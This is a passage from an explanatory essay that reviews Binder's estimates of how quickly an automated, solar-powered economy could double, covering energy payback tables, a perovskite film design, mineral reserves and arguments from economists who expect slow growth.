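| Industry | Payback with today's energy, years | Payback if all-electric and solar, years |
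|---|---|---|
| Electric power | 0.08 | 1.57 |
| Oil and gas | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Machine tools | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Iron and steel | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Computing | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Whole economy, growth rate per year | 1.15 | 0.48 |

In the solar economy, power generation alone limits growth to 1 / 1.57 = 0.64 a year, and the needs of the other industries lower it to 0.48, a doubling time of 17 months. The 1.57-year payback time is longer than the nine months to a year calculated earlier for the Kansas plant. The input-output figure probably also includes power lines and business services, and it relies on dollar values from 2017, when panels took more energy to make.

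With fossil fuels, no single industry comes close to limiting growth on its own. The economy still grows much more slowly than any single industry could, because each industry also needs the others' products. Suppose two industries each need one month of their own output and six months of the other's to double. Either could grow at a rate of 12 per year if it got the other's goods for free, but together they have a payback time of seven months and grow at only 1.7 per year.

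Free energy would raise the fossil economy's growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, cutting the doubling time from 7 months to 5.5, because machine tools, steel and other capital goods would then limit growth.

### A solar film that repays its energy in ten days

Binder next asks how quickly a solar power system could generate the energy used to build it if engineers designed it only for fast growth. His design replaces glass panels with a plastic film that is held to the ground by steel staples and lasts one year. The film has two light-absorbing layers of perovskite, a crystal that here contains lead or tin, iodine and cesium. Each layer is 0.5 microns thick, compared with 130 microns for a silicon wafer.

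The film weighs 143 grams per square meter, including its cables and voltage converters, while the Kansas plant weighs 24 kg per square meter of panel. Both deliver about 40 watts per square meter on average, and both take about 40 MJ per kilogram to make. The film's advantage therefore comes almost entirely from using about 170 times less material per square meter.

The next table covers a system with about 12 hours of storage and a 1,000 km power line. The split between the line and the converters is estimated from the masses in the design.

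| Part | MJ per watt of average output |
|---|---|
| Solar film | 0.15 |
| Cables and converters in the field | 0.07 |
| Power line | 0.50 |
| Iron-air batteries | 0.17 |
| Total | 0.90 |

A watt delivers 0.90 MJ in 900,000 seconds, so the system takes 10.4 days to deliver the energy used to build it. This would take 4.3 days without the long line and 28 days with a 3,000 km line.

The factories add almost as much energy as the system itself. In the notation used earlier, T is 10.4 days and b, which measures the energy in the factories, averages 15 days:

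g = 1 / (10.4 × (1 + 15 g)) = 0.053 per day

This is a doubling time of 13 days. Binder gets 16 days after allowing for the time to make the parts and build the factories. Aluminum smelting is the largest item, at 3.0 of the 10.4 days, because the power lines are made of aluminum. It also accounts for 30% of the energy in the factories.

### Do the design's assumptions hold?

Binder's chart of material energies uses primary energy, but the design mostly avoids mixing primary energy with delivered electricity. The design uses 76 GJ per tonne for aluminum, 37 for copper and 13 for steel, compared with 79, 35 and 17 for the all-electric figures in the earlier table. Aluminum's primary energy would be about 160 GJ per tonne.

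Other entries look too low. The figure for plastics is 28 GJ per tonne, compared with the 80 GJ used earlier, apparently because the design leaves out the energy in the coal, oil or gas that becomes the plastic. Including that energy would add about 1.5 days to the payback time, and using 17 GJ per tonne for steel would add about half a day.

The silicon switches in the converters are a larger problem. The design includes 4 grams of them per square meter of film, and the energy to make them is put at 66 MJ per kilogram. Judging by their thermodynamic minimum, only about a quarter of that mass is silicon. At the rates in the silicon section, making a finished wafer takes about 1.7 MJ per gram. If processing it into switches takes a tenth of the electricity needed for advanced chips, that adds 4 MJ per gram. The switches would then take almost 6 MJ per square meter instead of 0.26, which adds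 2.5 days.

Together, these corrections raise the payback time from 10.4 to about 15 days and the doubling time from 16 to about 20 days.

The result depends much more on the storage batteries. Iron-air cells store energy by turning iron oxide into iron and release it when the iron rusts. Making them takes about 14 MJ per kWh of storage, compared with roughly 500 MJ for the batteries considered earlier. With the earlier batteries, 12 hours of storage would take 6 MJ per watt, and the system would need about 80 days to generate the energy used to build it and a little over two months to double.

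Nobody has deployed iron-air cells of this design at scale, and their catalyst has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests. Simpler catalysts would lower the efficiency only slightly, from 55% to about 50%. A system with no storage generates the energy used to build it in 12.3 days and doubles in 23 days, but its factories can run only in daylight. This is a problem for the smelters that make its aluminum, because smelting cells freeze within hours of losing power.

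**Perovskite cells.** Nobody has mass-produced two-layer perovskite panels. Binder assumes 25% efficiency, the top of his own 22 to 25% range for panels, while the laboratory record for small cells is 28%. Durability, the usual worry about perovskites, matters less when the system is growing this fast. If the film lasted three months instead of a year, the maximum growth rate would fall by about 2%. But once growth stopped, replacing the film and everything else in the system every year would take about 3% of its output, and replacing it every three months would take 11%.

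A system that delivers 100 TW, several times the world's current energy use, would need 310,000 tonnes of cesium and 9.1 million tonnes of iodine. Known reserves are at most 190,000 tonnes of cesium and 6.3 million tonnes of iodine, enough for roughly 60 to 70 TW. Binder suggests extracting iodine from seawater and designing cells without cesium.

The rate of mining would be a problem sooner, because the first 18 TW would need 1.6 million tonnes of iodine, roughly 50 years of current production at about 30,000 tonnes a year. Recycling would add almost nothing at that pace. Tin and nickel reserves would last until about 500 TW and copper reserves until 1,100 TW, which would cover less than a fifth of the world's land.

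**Factory sizes and building times.** Binder used the AI model Claude to design the lightest plant for each of 36 processes and to estimate how long each would take to build. The smelter results are plausible. He gets a b of 16 days for a smelting cell, while the earlier estimate for a large modern cell was 23 days. Using 23 days adds only half a day to the doubling time.

As a check, he recalculated the growth rate with the equipment American industry uses today, and the doubling time before lags rose from 13 to 32 days. The building times are more doubtful, since most plants would have to go up in two to three weeks. Tesla's Shanghai car factory, one of the fastest large projects, took 168 days. If every plant took six months to build, with the energy spread evenly over that time, the system would double in about 33 days.

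### Which limit comes next

The 16-day doubling time applies only to the power system. If cheap solar film powered factories like today's, growth would still be below the 1.5 a year that Binder calculates if energy were free. Only the fourth row of the table includes lags.

| Case | Growth rate per year | Doubling time | What sets the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's methods and fuels | 1.15 | 7 months | energy and capital goods together |
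| The same with free energy | 1.5 | 5.5 months | machine tools, steel and other capital goods |
| All-electric, today's solar panels | 0.48 | 17 months | power plants |
| Solar film, power system only | 16 | 16 days | power lines, smelters and building time |
| Solar film with today's factories | under 1.5 | over 5.5 months | capital goods |

Binder thinks mining and smelting could probably keep up with the solar film. He is less sure about vehicles, robots and chips, which have long supply chains and need precise manufacturing. The earlier estimates of fabrication energy for robots and chips support that doubt. Nobody has worked out a minimal design for robot or chip factories as Binder did for solar power, so there is no good evidence that a whole economy could double in weeks.

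### Starting from today's economy

The growth rates above apply once an economy has shifted towards making machines. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder also estimates how long that shift would take if Americans kept their current level of consumption. The machinery and metal industries could double their output within months, because they start small and the rest of the economy could supply them. Electricity and other utilities would grow slowest, because they are already large and need a lot of equipment to expand.

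Utility output would take 4.3 years to double with current working hours, or 2.4 years with factories running around the clock. Construction lags would lengthen the 2.4 years to about four. The next doubling would take about two years, because by then the economy would be making mostly capital goods. If people saved only 30% of output and construction lags averaged a year, the first doubling would take 6.7 years.

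Scrapping shops and houses for parts would save a few months at most. People still use most of those buildings, and housing is of little use to factories. Energy is therefore also the tightest limit during the transition, even though the calculation includes fossil fuels.

### Ore depletion

Davidson and Hadshar doubt that raw materials will limit growth, because shortages have never stopped it before. They note that miners have found better methods and manufacturers have switched materials. But past growth was much slower, so this record is weak evidence about an economy that doubles every year.

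Binder's estimate in *The AI Industrial Explosion* is more useful because it covers the metals one by one. Copper is the main concern among the bulk metals. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the stock means mining about as much again. If the economy grew tenfold, the grade of mined ore would fall to about 0.15%. Below roughly 0.1%, most copper atoms are inside ordinary rock minerals instead of separate copper minerals, and extracting them could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

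For ore containing 0.15% copper, the rule from the copper section gives about 130 GJ per tonne of copper, three times the energy for 0.6% ore. But the Kansas plant contains so little copper that this would raise its total energy by only 4%. Binder likewise finds that poorer metal ores would lower growth by only about 0.02 a year over the first several doublings. Copper would matter more if miners could not open new mines fast enough, which his calculation doesn't cover.

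### Economists who expect slow growth

Most economists expect far less from AI. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, cites a well-known estimate that it will add about 1% to American GDP over a decade. He objects that this estimate assumes AI will stay at its 2023 abilities. He argues that full automation would bring fast growth, so anyone who forecasts slow growth is in effect forecasting that machines will not replace workers.

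That is convincing for factories, but it depends on full automation. If people still had to do one task in 20, Binder calculates that production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, because they could move to that task from all the others. Twenty-fold growth is 4.3 doublings, or about five years at his pace. After that, labor would limit growth again unless machines could do the remaining tasks.

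The two sides also measure different things, GDP and physical output. Childcare and live music could stay scarce and become expensive while steel output doubles every year, in which case GDP would grow more slowly than physical output. Energy and output diverge in the same way in Lemoine's model, described earlier.

Owners would also have to reinvest most of what the machines made. Americans now consume about four-fifths of their output, and much of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Binder expects competition between companies and countries to push reinvestment up, since within two years a country that saved everything would produce twice as much as a rival that started out equal but saved half. He estimates that the economy would double every 20 months if owners reinvested only half.
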